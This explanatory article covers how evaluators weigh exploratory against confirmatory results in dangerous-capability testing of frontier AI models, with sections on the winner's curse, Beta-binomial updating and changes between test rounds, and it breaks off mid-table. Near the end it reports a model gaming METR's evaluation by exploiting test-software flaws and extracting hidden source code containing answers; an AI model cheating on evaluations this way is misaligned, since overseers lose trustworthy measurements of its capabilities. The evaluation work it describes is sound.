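# Weighing exploratory findings when a follow-up test checks a dangerous AI capability

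## Two rounds of testing on one model

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could help cause severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding a novice through making a pathogen. AI developers and government institutes run these tests mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, and usually before release. Evaluators often test in two rounds. They first probe the model widely, changing tasks and instructions as they learn. If they find something alarming, they run a planned test of that one ability on the same model. Sometimes the planned test gives a weaker result than the probing did, and the evaluators must decide how much weight to give the earlier result. Medical statisticians have long faced a similar problem when a small early trial has better results than the larger trial that follows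 it.

### What a threshold triggers

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a capability as dangerous if it loosens a constraint that would otherwise have kept some actor from a harmful outcome. On this view, evaluators have to name the outcome, the actor and the constraint. They can seldom test the harm itself safely, so they use stand-ins. A common one in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to find a "flag" hidden inside a target computer system. Each attempt succeeds or fails, so a hundred attempts yield a count of successes and failures.

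A threshold is the level of measured capability at which a policy requires action. Developers have mostly written these policies for themselves. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine contain capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Before release, a model that reaches High needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, which the company defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development too, and OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified safeguards adequate to that level. In August 2026 the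 company said it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds an earlier alert threshold for each "critical capability level", meant to warn that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which in most cases includes tighter security and deployment protections. If the model is far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include moving the alert threshold.

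A false alarm is declaring a capability over the threshold when it is below, and a miss is the reverse. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's report on current practice, developers have reason to send too many models for further assessment, because overlooking a harmful capability is worse than running another test. That is a good argument for a low bar to follow-up testing, but a weaker guide to interpreting the results. At that stage, a false alarm leads to a delayed model or safeguards against something the model cannot do, rather than just an extra test.

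### Why testing starts with exploration

Before evaluators have worked with a model, they do not know what it can do or how to get it to do it. Its performance depends on elicitation, which means the prompts, tools, scaffolding and effort that evaluators use to bring out its abilities. Scaffolding is software around the model that lets it, for instance, manage files or work through a long task in steps. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, says that users can improve a model's capabilities in ways that nobody foresees, so the full range is hard to assess. A test written beforehand covers only the abilities and prompts that its writers thought of. Some of the institute's expert testers therefore begin with only a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model gets.

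Limited time and money are also reasons to test in rounds. Before February 2025, the AI Security Institute described a pilot scheme with tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days and cover many areas with low accuracy. A surprising or worrying result leads to a week or two of hand-tuned elicitation and some expert probing, and a large jump in capability can lead to several weeks of testing by full expert teams and sometimes studies of human users. Developers do something similar on a smaller scale when they run part of a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) and run all of it only if the first scores come near an area of concern. The Frontier Model Forum also describes this practice. OpenAI runs automated evaluations first, with performance levels chosen beforehand as warning thresholds. Its internal Safety Advisory Group can then ask for "deep dives", which may include expert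 probing, laboratory studies or outside testers.

The later testing in these schemes is deeper, but it can still be exploratory rather than fixed in advance. The middle tier at Britain's AI Security Institute includes developing new attack strategies, and a deep dive at OpenAI may consist of experts probing the model freely. Neither organisation gives a formula for combining the stages. OpenAI relies on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The AI Security Institute listed as an open scientific question how far results from one tier can substitute for results from a higher one.

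### Exploratory and confirmatory rounds

In an exploratory round, evaluators may change the tasks, prompts and hypotheses as results come in. A confirmatory round comes later and tests one stated claim, using tasks, scoring and a decision rule that evaluators fix before the runs begin. Real evaluations often fall between the two.

On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal evaluations and some expert assessment, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for its unreleased model Astra. It kept testing Astra but paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, reports that the company now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of attacks on known software flaws, but its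 training data might have contained the answers, so staff built a new set from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In separate expert-led tests on a hardened browser and operating system, Astra found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks.

OpenAI did not say whether it had decided on the tasks and the pass mark before the later runs, so the follow-up may not have been strictly confirmatory. This made little difference to the conclusion, as did the weight still given to the August results, because the early and late evidence agreed, but the weighting matters when they disagree.

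An exploratory result is relevant to the follow-up because both rounds test the same model. A medical researcher who draws on an earlier trial has to ask whether its patients resembled the later ones, but a model stays the same between rounds unless somebody retrains it or changes its set-up. If the tasks and elicitation are also similar, ten exploratory runs and forty confirmatory runs are all evidence about the same ability, and evaluators who ignore the exploratory runs discard relevant evidence.

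However, the exploratory result influenced the follow-up's design. Evaluators chose this capability because it had scored high. They probably wrote the new tasks to resemble those on which the model had succeeded, and they may have kept the prompts that worked. Luck in the exploratory runs doesn't affect the new runs themselves. If a model succeeds on 15% of attempts in the long run, each new attempt has a 15% chance, whatever happened before. But that luck helped determine which capability was tested again. Another capability, equally strong but unlucky in its few exploratory runs, got no follow-up. Exploratory scores that lead to a follow-up therefore tend to be too high, which is known as a selection effect.

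The AI Security Institute guards against a related problem by tuning elicitation on one set of tasks and testing on another, since reusing tasks can make a model look more capable than it is. This protects the later test's score from inflation but doesn't correct the exploratory score that prompted the test.

### Success rates and the Beta-binomial update

A task family is a group of similar tasks that evaluators treat as measuring one capability. The model's success rate on a family, written *p*, is the share of attempts it would complete in the long run under a given elicitation. Evaluators never observe *p* directly, so they infer which values are plausible from the number of successes *s* and failures *f*.

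The likelihood expresses how well each possible value of *p* accounts for the observed counts. Take 3 successes in 10 runs. If the true rate were 30%, exactly this result would turn up about 27% of the time; if the true rate were 10%, about 6% of the time. The data therefore favour 30% over 10% by a factor of more than four, though they do not exclude 10%. For independent runs with a common success rate, the likelihood is proportional to

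*p*^*s* × (1 − *p*)^*f*.

A prior is a distribution over the possible values of *p* that represents what evaluators believe, or are willing to assume, before they see the new runs. The posterior is the distribution after they account for those runs. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood.

The calculation is simple if the prior is a Beta distribution. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior has a density proportional to *p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1). After *s* successes and *f* failures, multiplying by the likelihood adds *s* and *f* to the exponents, so the posterior is Beta(*a* + *s*, *b* + *f*). This is the Beta-binomial update. The mean of a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution is *a*/(*a* + *b*). With a Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, 3 successes and 7 failures give Beta(4, 8), whose mean is 33%.

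The numbers *a* and *b* behave like successes and failures already counted, and the larger their sum, the less new data shifts the mean. Beta(1, 9) and Beta(4, 36) both have a mean of 10%. After 3 successes in 10 runs, the mean rises to 20% from the Beta(1, 9) prior but to only 14% from the Beta(4, 36) prior. Evaluators can therefore set how much earlier data counts by choosing how much to add to *a* and *b* before the new runs come in.

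Updating in stages also gives the same answer as updating all at once. If ten more runs bring 1 success and 9 failures, Beta(4, 8) becomes Beta(5, 17), which is what the evaluators would have got by starting with Beta(1, 1) and entering all 20 runs together. The posterior from an exploratory round can therefore serve as the prior for a confirmatory one, provided that both rounds measure the same *p* and the statistical model also accounts for how the evaluators chose that *p*.

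A posterior gives the probability that *p* is above the threshold, but evaluators still need a rule for how high that probability must be before they declare a crossing. Requiring a lower probability means fewer misses but more false alarms.

### A running example

In a hypothetical case, evaluators test one model on 20 task families, each a different kind of network attack, with 10 runs per family. They have said beforehand that they will follow up any family with at least 4 successes. One family has exactly 4, and the rest have fewer. The evaluators then give the same model 40 fresh runs on that family, and it succeeds in 6. The threshold is a success rate of 20%.

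| | Runs | Successes | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected family, exploratory round | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Other 19 families, exploratory round | 190 | 16 | 8.4% |
| Selected family, confirmatory round | 40 | 6 | 15% |

Real thresholds are rarely this simple. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, for example, describes in words what a model can do to well-defended systems, and a success rate on test tasks is only a proxy for it. But using a single number lets readers see exactly where treatments of the exploratory round differ.

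The evaluators could discard the exploratory round for the selected family and report 6 successes in 40 runs, or 15%, which is below the threshold. This would prevent a lucky early score from swaying the result. But 40 runs leave considerable uncertainty about *p*, and the ten discarded runs came from the same model. What are the drawbacks of ignoring them, and in particular, how many more misses would result?

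The evaluators could instead pool the two rounds, which gives 10 successes in 50 runs, or 20%, exactly on the threshold. The staged Beta-binomial update pools them in the same way if the evaluators enter the exploratory counts unadjusted. Pooling gives each exploratory run the same weight as a run from the planned test. It is doubtful that the exploratory runs deserve that weight, since the evaluators chose this family from 20 only because it scored high.

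Or they could discount the exploratory round by counting each of its runs as a fraction of a run, which puts the combined rate between 15% and 20%. Statisticians can do this with a power prior, which brings earlier studies into the analysis of a new one using a discount weight *a*0 between 0 and 1. The evaluators would have to explain how they chose the fraction, preferably without having looked at which value gives the answer they want. They would also have to explain why giving the exploratory round less weight is the right remedy if its rate of 4 in 10 was too high to begin with.

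## How choosing what to follow up inflates a finding

In the running example, the selected family scored 40% in the exploratory round and 15% in the confirmatory round. Selection alone could produce a drop like this. Economists call this kind of selection effect the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win it.

### The winner's curse step by step

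Suppose evaluators could repeat the whole exploratory round many times. Each family's score would vary between rounds because it rests on only a few runs, but its average would approach the family's true success rate. Evaluators who chose one family beforehand and reported its score, whatever it was, would therefore be right on average.

Now suppose they report only the highest score each time. The highest score is always at least as high as the score of the family that is truly best, so its average is at least that family's true rate. The family they pick cannot have a higher true rate than the best one, and sometimes it has a lower one. Writing E for the average over all the repetitions,

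E[highest score] ≥ highest true rate ≥ E[true rate of the selected family].

If another family can sometimes outscore the best one by luck, the first inequality is strict, and the reported score is too high on average. Each measurement is unbiased on its own, and the bias comes entirely from choosing which one to report after seeing them all.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the size of the effect for normally distributed scores. Let *e* be the standard deviation of the measurement error and *s* the standard deviation of the true rates. If the errors are independent, the best of several candidates overstates its true rate on average by

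*k* × *e*² / √(*s*² + *e*²),

where *k* grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 1.03 for four to 1.77 for sixteen. More runs per candidate make *e* smaller and so reduce the overstatement. Real differences between candidates reduce it too, because the winner then more often wins on merit.

With ten runs per family and a true rate of 10%, *e* is about 9.5 percentage points. If all 20 families in the example had that true rate, *s* would be zero and the formula would give an overstatement of about 18 points. Forty runs per family would cut this to about 9 points. If the true rates varied and *s* were also 9.5 points, ten runs per family would overstate the winner's rate by about 12.5 points.

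A cut-off inflates scores in the same way, even with a single candidate. Hu and Tang consider a change to a system whose true effect is to make it worse by one standard deviation of the measurement error. The measured effect is right on average. But if developers adopt the change only when it appears to help, the measurement is too favourable by an average of 1.53 standard deviations in the cases where they adopt it.

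### Four successes in ten runs

Over all 20 families in the example, the evaluators saw 20 successes in 200 runs, or 10%. A natural question is how often their cut-off of 4 successes in 10 runs would lead to a follow-up if every family had a true rate of 10%. The chances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes are then 0.349, 0.387, 0.194 and 0.057. That leaves a chance of 0.013 that a given family reaches 4. The chance that at least one of the 20 does is

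1 − 0.987²⁰ ≈ 0.23.

So in nearly one exploratory round in four, the evaluators would find something to follow up although no family differed from the others. The highest of the 20 scores would average 30%, three times the true rate. (The normal formula gives slightly less because success counts at low rates are lopsided.)

The figure of 0.23 is not the probability that the finding is luck, because the calculation leaves out how many families really have high success rates. It helps to compare families with different true rates.

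| True success rate | Chance of reaching 4 in 10 | Average score when it does | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3% | 41% | 31 points |
| 20% | 12% | 43% | 23 points |
| 40% | 62% | 50% | 10 points |
| 60% | 95% | 62% | 2 points |

A family whose true rate is 20%, exactly on the threshold, is about nine times as likely to get a follow-up as one whose true rate is 10%. Reaching the cut-off is therefore real evidence of capability, even after selection. But evaluators who take the 40% score at face value are relying on the least informative part of the result, because the two families' scores barely differ when they reach the cut-off, averaging 43% and 41%.

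The cut-off also misses a family at 20% about seven times in eight. A higher cut-off would lead to fewer lucky follow-ups but miss even more of these families.

### What evaluators can select

Evaluators may choose other things besides the task family after seeing results, such as the prompt. If they try three equally good prompts on each family and keep the best score, they have 60 chances instead of 20 to see 4 successes. If runs are independent and the true success rate is 10% throughout, the probability of at least one follow-up rises from 0.23 to 0.54.

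When the evaluators stop testing can matter even more. Suppose they plan ten runs per family but check the results after five, and stop there if the score is at least 40% (2 in 5). A family with a true rate of 10% then has an 8.5% chance of reaching 40% at one of the two checks, compared with 1.3% if they check only after ten runs. Across 20 such families, the chance of at least one follow-up is 83%.

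Choices about scoring are harder to count. In one run, the model might obtain an administrator's password but never read the flag. The evaluators could reasonably count this as a success, but they may have considered doing so only because the task family already looked interesting. Evaluators can also form the hypothesis after seeing the data. If they notice that several scattered successes involved outdated web servers, they may define "attacks on outdated web servers" as a task family. This family will have a high exploratory score because they built it around the successes.

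*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists such choices for behavioural experiments on AI systems, including the model version, prompt wording, randomness setting, computing budget, number of retries and treatment of refused or unreadable answers. Trying another combination takes seconds and costs pennies, whereas a psychologist would have to recruit and pay more people. Vaccaro simulated experiments on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just seen. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis, the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have picked a few combinations and reported a human-like bias that seemed to hold across several models.

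Selection can inflate a finding even when evaluators ran only one analysis. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken explained why in 2013, calling the problem a garden of forking paths. As Ashton (2026) restates their argument in *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract*, analysts face many legitimate choices, and if they make those choices after seeing the results, the finding reflects selection as well as evidence. This applies to a single analysis because different data would have led the analysts to choose another one.

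In the example, the evaluators followed up one family, but they would have followed up any other that reached 4 successes. The probability of 0.013 would be right only if they would have tested this particular family whatever the results. Otherwise, the relevant probability is the chance of getting any result that would have led them to a similar claim. That is at least 0.23, and higher if they would also have adjusted the prompt or the scoring. This can happen without dishonesty, and the evaluators may not know what they would have done.

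Ashton argues that AI assistants make the problem worse in data analysis. A new version of an analysis takes seconds rather than hours, the assistant keeps no record of earlier versions unless the analyst asks for one, and each change feels like a step towards the right answer. Ashton does not measure the effect. Exploratory testing of a model is similar, in that rewriting a prompt after a failed run feels like fixing a fault, and evaluators may not think of it as another chance to get a positive result by luck.

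### Luck and configurations that fit the test

A score can also be too high, even without luck, because evaluators selected a configuration (a combination of prompt, scaffold and settings) that suits the tasks they tested. Suppose they try five scaffolds on the same ten tasks, and one happens to list the contents of every folder, which reveals the flag on three tasks. That scaffold scores best, and will score just as well if rerun on the same ten tasks, but its score overstates the success rate on the task family as a whole.

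A faulty scorer can have the same effect. If it accepts any text in the format of a flag, the prompt that leads the model to make up the most flags will score highest.

Rerunning the same configuration on the same tasks removes the luck but reproduces the other error. New tasks expose a scaffold that suited only the old ones, but the scorer will still credit made-up flags until someone corrects it or reads the transcripts. In the running example, the 40 confirmatory runs could be four attempts at each of the ten exploratory tasks or one attempt at each of 40 new tasks. Four attempts at each old task would give a fairly good estimate of how the model does on those ten, but much less information about the rest of the family.

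Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) show in *Large Language Model Hacking* how much the choice of model and prompt can change a conclusion. They studied language models that label texts for social science, for example by sorting sentences from party manifestos into economically left-wing and right-wing. They repeated 37 labelling tasks with 18 models and at least five prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, once with human labels, which they treated as correct, and once with the labels from each combination of model and prompt.

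When a plausible configuration was chosen at random, the conclusion was wrong in about 31% of cases for the most capable models and 50% for the smallest. The models' labels hid real differences more often than they created false ones. Errors were most common near the cut-off for statistical significance, where the rate approached 70%. But at least one configuration produced a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none.

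Baumann and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero, so rerunning a chosen configuration on the same texts would give nearly the same labels and the same false difference. A researcher could mistake this for a successful replication.

The 94.4% figure shows what a determined search could find, and it includes the weakest models as well as the best. It does not show how often honest researchers arrive at such a result. The models, from the Llama 3, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-4o families, are also well behind today's. The study is most similar to dangerous-capability evaluations in which a language model judges whether a run succeeded. Evaluators choose the judge and its prompt, and if they settle on these after seeing the scores, more runs with the same judge will not reveal the mistake.

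### Picking the best prompt

Evaluators can still pick the best prompt when they want to know the most a model can do. The search for that prompt is then part of the measurement, and an average over mediocre prompts would give the wrong answer, since an attacker can also keep trying until something works. Selection also hardly matters if a single success is enough to answer the question. When experts get a model to produce a working attack on a hardened browser, as OpenAI reported for Astra, the attack works however many attempts came before it.

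Selecting the prompt with the best score inflates the estimate of its success rate. If ten prompts all have a true rate of 20% and each gets ten runs, the best score will average 41%, more than twice the true rate. Choosing that prompt does no harm here because all ten are equally good, but its score is a very poor estimate of its true rate.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, separate two questions that people tend to confuse. One is which prompt did best on the data used in the search. The other is how well a system will do on new data if its developers run the search with a given budget and then use the prompt it returns. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities can use the winning score to answer the first question, but they usually need an answer to something closer to the second. They can keep the winning prompt, but they need new data to learn how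 good it is.

Hu and Tang illustrate this inflation with GEPA, a program that improves a prompt by examining failures, rewriting the instructions and keeping the version that scores best on a fixed validation set. They gave it 16 validation items and checked the resulting prompts on 600 others. On TREC, a set of questions to sort by type, the gain was 38.8 points on the validation items and 19.2 on the others. On Banking77, a set of bank customers' queries, it was 18.8 points on the validation items and 1.2 on the others, which is within the margin of error. Someone who saw only the validation scores could not have told which prompt was much better and which had hardly improved.

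Even a score from new data may understate the most the model can do, because the search may have missed a better prompt. Selection inflates the original score, but keeping that score is not a sound way to correct for an incomplete search. The amount of inflation depends on the number of runs and candidates, and is unrelated to how much better the best undiscovered prompt is. It would be clearer to report the score from new data and describe separately how thorough the search was.

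### How large the inflation is in practice

Researchers have measured this inflation mostly on ordinary benchmarks rather than tests of dangerous capabilities. Hu and Tang planned their main study in writing before the first run. In it, small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, four versions at a time, and kept a version if it scored better on a fixed set of items. With 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance in the fourth.

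When a newer Qwen model started from an instruction that was already good, the loop had little left to improve. In the four planned repetitions with 16 items, it reported average gains of 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and stayed level on Banking77. Evaluators therefore can't rely on a rising score alone to tell whether elicitation is still improving.

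The inflation is much smaller on large benchmarks. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how far the top score on a leaderboard overstates the leading model's performance. The estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points across 14 benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, where they compared 173 models on 500 software engineering tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points. Correcting for it would lower the leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%, and 7 of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score during 2025 were smaller than this correction. As a check, Xu and colleagues repeatedly used half of each benchmark's tasks to rank the models and the other half to score them again. The top model's first score was off by an average of 2.4 points.

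Most of the inflation in these two studies comes from the sample of tasks rather than from luck in individual runs. A model that leads because the benchmark happens to contain tasks that suit it will lead again if someone reruns the same tasks. Xu and colleagues point out that keeping the tasks secret doesn't help either, because the effect occurs even if no developer has tuned a model to the tasks. Hu and Tang expect randomness between runs to make the winner's curse larger.

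Zhang and colleagues report a similar order of magnitude for prompt searches, though their figures are harder to interpret. On mathematics and law questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the best prompt's score exceeded a reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and search method. The reference value is a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts. At the setting they used, a prompt that scores ten points higher gets only about 10% more weight, so the reference is close to a plain average. Part of the gap must be the best prompt's real advantage, so the inflation is probably smaller than the gap.

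An exploratory round with ten runs per family is much closer in size to the 16-item loops than to a 500-task leaderboard, so inflation of 10 or 20 points is plausible. The binomial calculation gives the same range. New data remove this bias but not the noise. When Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 unused items, the reported gains were right on average, but a single estimate was typically off by about 6 points. The 40 confirmatory runs in the example have a similar standard error, which is larger than the 5-point gap between the observed 15% and the 20% threshold.

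Outside AI, the best-known evidence comes from projects that repeat published studies with new data. The new effects are usually smaller than the original ones. Heyard and Held (2025) call this shrinkage in *Meta-regression to explain shrinkage and heterogeneity in large-scale replication projects*. In a psychology project published in 2015, 97% of 100 original studies had a statistically significant result, but only 36% of the replications had a significant result in the same direction. The replication effects were on average half as large as the original ones (Macrì-Demartino, Egidi and colleagues, *Mixture priors for replication studies*, 2024). In a smaller experimental economics project, all 18 original results were significant and 61% of them replicated.

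A much larger project had similar results. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) attempted to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. About half of the papers replicated by the usual standard of a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. The median effect fell from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Small replication samples are unlikely to explain most of the failures, since the typical replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

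The project selected only positive results, so Tyner and colleagues expected effects to shrink somewhat in the replications for that reason alone. But when they collected all the results from a sample of 200 papers, 89.6% were significant, so leaving out the rest cannot have made much difference. Much of the filtering had probably happened earlier, when researchers decided which analyses to report and journals decided which papers to publish. Heyard and Held mention publication bias and questionable research practices as the usual explanations for shrinkage, but the original studies and their replications also differed in their participants and methods, which can change the true effect.

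Evaluators should not borrow a rule such as "halve the exploratory result" from psychology, because psychology's replication figures combine the winner's curse with unreported analyses and real differences between studies, in unknown proportions. In an AI evaluation, evaluators can calculate the effect of the winner's curse, at least roughly, if they recorded how many families, prompts and scorers they tried, how many runs each received, and what would have led them to follow up. If they recorded only the 4 successes in 10 runs, they cannot tell whether that was the best of 20 results or of 200.

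## When the two rounds do not measure the same thing

The winner's curse inflates an exploratory score even if the model and the test stay the same. A second reason to discount the exploratory round is that the success rate *p* may have changed between rounds. In the running example, the score may have fallen from 40% to 15% because the evaluators wrote harder tasks, shortened the time limit or received the model with a safety filter switched on. The 40% could then be accurate for the exploratory round's conditions, which the confirmatory round did not reproduce.

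### Exchangeability

Runs from two rounds are exchangeable if knowing which round a run came from would not change anyone's expectations about its result. Evaluators can check this by imagining one run from each round before seeing either result. If they have a reason to think one is more likely to succeed, the runs are not exchangeable. Formally, the probability of a given sequence of successes and failures must not depend on the order of the runs.

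By Bruno de Finetti's theorem, if evaluators would also regard any number of further runs as exchangeable, their beliefs are the same as if all the runs were independent and shared one unknown success rate. The Beta-binomial update uses this model, so adding exploratory counts to confirmatory ones assumes that the runs are exchangeable across rounds.

The tasks need not be equally hard if evaluators draw them for both rounds at random from one pool, because a hard task is then as likely to appear in one round as in the other. But runs can be exchangeable within each round and not between rounds, for instance if every exploratory run had a two-hour limit and every confirmatory run had a thirty-minute limit.

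More exploratory runs would shrink the winner's curse, but they would not correct for a difference between the rounds. A thousand runs with a two-hour limit only give a more precise estimate of the success rate under that limit. The direction of the error is also less predictable than with the winner's curse, since a change between rounds can raise or lower the later score. If the model became more capable after the exploratory round, including the early runs lowers the estimate and makes the test more likely to miss a dangerous capability.

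### A newer checkpoint

Developers often keep training a model while others test it, so evaluators may receive a newer version for the second round. Further training usually raises capability scores, though training a model to refuse dangerous requests can lower them.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American developer Anthropic, on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint had completed the attack in 6 of 10. The institute allowed up to 100 million tokens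 per attempt both times. (Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.)

Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance could produce such a gap. If the 20 attempts, 9 of them completed, were divided at random into two groups of ten, the completed attempts would split 3 and 6, or more unevenly, in either direction about 37% of the time. These runs alone are therefore not enough to tell whether one checkpoint is better or the gap is due to luck.

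These results also do not show that the checkpoints were equally good. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, ten attempts with each checkpoint would give a statistically significant difference only about one time in eight. Evaluators would need roughly 50 attempts with each to detect that difference four times in five. A high p-value from a small sample is therefore a poor reason to pool two rounds.

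Other results make it more likely that the improvement was real. The newer checkpoint completed the institute's second range, Cooling Tower, an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint had never completed it. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, a test that combines the two ranges gives a p-value of about 0.07. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change estimates of what it can do. That is plausible, though these 40 or so attempts are moderate evidence for it.

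Evaluators can usually detect a new checkpoint more easily from their records than from scores. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of simulated network attacks, lists the agent software, its version, the model checkpoint and the service that ran the model for each system tested. Only some of the checkpoint names contain a date, and a developer could update the model behind an undated name without testers noticing. Records can also reveal mistakes. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a study of how test conditions affect safety scores, excluded 2,000 responses because they had come from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro.

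### Budgets, elicitation and safeguards

A larger token or time budget usually raises the later score, but the size of the gain varies widely between tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) compared typical evaluation budgets with much larger ones. On 12 expert-level mathematics problems from FrontierMath, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points. On SWE-Bench Pro's software tasks, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points. All ten models that attempted AISI's capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

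Scores also depend on how many answers a model may submit. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeatedly, which added 6 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, repeated submission added 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was correct and 9 points when they did not. Exploratory testers can easily give this kind of help without thinking of it as part of the test. If a tester tells the model that an exploit failed and asks it to try again, but the planned test allows one answer and gives no feedback, the later score will probably be lower.

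If evaluators recorded how many tokens the model had used when it succeeded, they can correct for a larger budget without new runs by counting only the successes that came within the smaller budget. Suppose the exploratory runs had 5 million tokens each and the confirmatory runs had 50 million. The evaluators would report the confirmatory success rate at both budgets, but compare only the 5-million-token rate with the exploratory score. This correction is approximate, because a model that knows it has a large budget may work more slowly at the start.

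They cannot replace this with a standard allowance for extra tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that performance on its two ranges rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase added a similar amount, with no plateau. But when McFadyen and colleagues looked at a partly newer set of five models on The Last Ones, two of them levelled off before 100 million tokens. These were the oldest model, which made little progress, and the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint, which already completed most of the steps.

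Choosing a budget also involves a trade-off between comparing rounds and finding out the most a model can do. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its shorter cyber tasks so that it can compare them over time, although it knows this understates what they can do. Evaluators of a single model can avoid much of this trade-off by running the follow-up at the full budget and also reporting results at the smaller one.

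Better prompts and tools also raise scores. But elicitation may get worse between rounds. For example, an expert may adjust the prompt after every failure in the exploratory round, while the confirmatory round uses a single prompt for all tasks. To measure the effect of such changes, evaluators can run the old and new configurations on the same fresh tasks.

Safeguards lower a capability score if the model refuses or a filter blocks its output, so switching them off between rounds tends to raise the score. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final model and a "railfree" version, which apparently had fewer restrictions. Evaluators with only one version can count refusals and blocked responses in the transcripts. If refusals account for many of the failures, the score partly measures the safeguards, and those runs are not evidence of inability.

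### Question format and scaffolds

A change that looks like presentation alone can move a score. In the main part of his study, Gringras collected 60,112 scored responses from six models on four safety benchmarks. The models answered directly or through one of three scaffolds. One scaffold let the model use simple tools such as a calculator, and another had a second copy of the model criticise the first answer. Each of these two lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as practically negligible.

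The third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered the score by 7.3 points. It has the model split a question into parts, answer the parts separately and combine the answers. On multiple-choice questions, the splitting step usually dropped the answer options, so the model worked on the parts without seeing the options. When Gringras put the options back on 200 of the questions, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of the points they had lost, and the fifth recovered none. Evaluators who suspect that a particular change affected a score can likewise restore one element at a time and measure how much of the old score returns.

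Models differed widely in ways the averages did not show. On questions that test sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. An evaluator who used one model's correction to adjust the other's score would have increased the error.

In a separate experiment with 4,400 responses from five models, Gringras asked the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. He designed the experiment after seeing the main results but fixed the design before collecting the data. The open-ended form raised safety scores by about 5 points on a bias benchmark, 6 on a truthfulness benchmark and 20 on sycophancy. It lowered the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test used for comparison, by 9 points. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model scored the open-ended ones,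 so part of each gap may come from the scoring.

Gringras tested what he calls proxy safety properties, such as bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and excessive refusal. He did not test dangerous capabilities, so his results don't justify assuming a difference of 5 to 20 points in a hacking evaluation. The study does give evaluators reason to check how format and scaffold affect results on their own tasks before treating two rounds as comparable.

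### Scoring and cheating

A change of scorer can move the result in either direction while the model's behaviour stays the same. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme case. METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated by exploiting flaws in the test software or using methods that the task had ruled out. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

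| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
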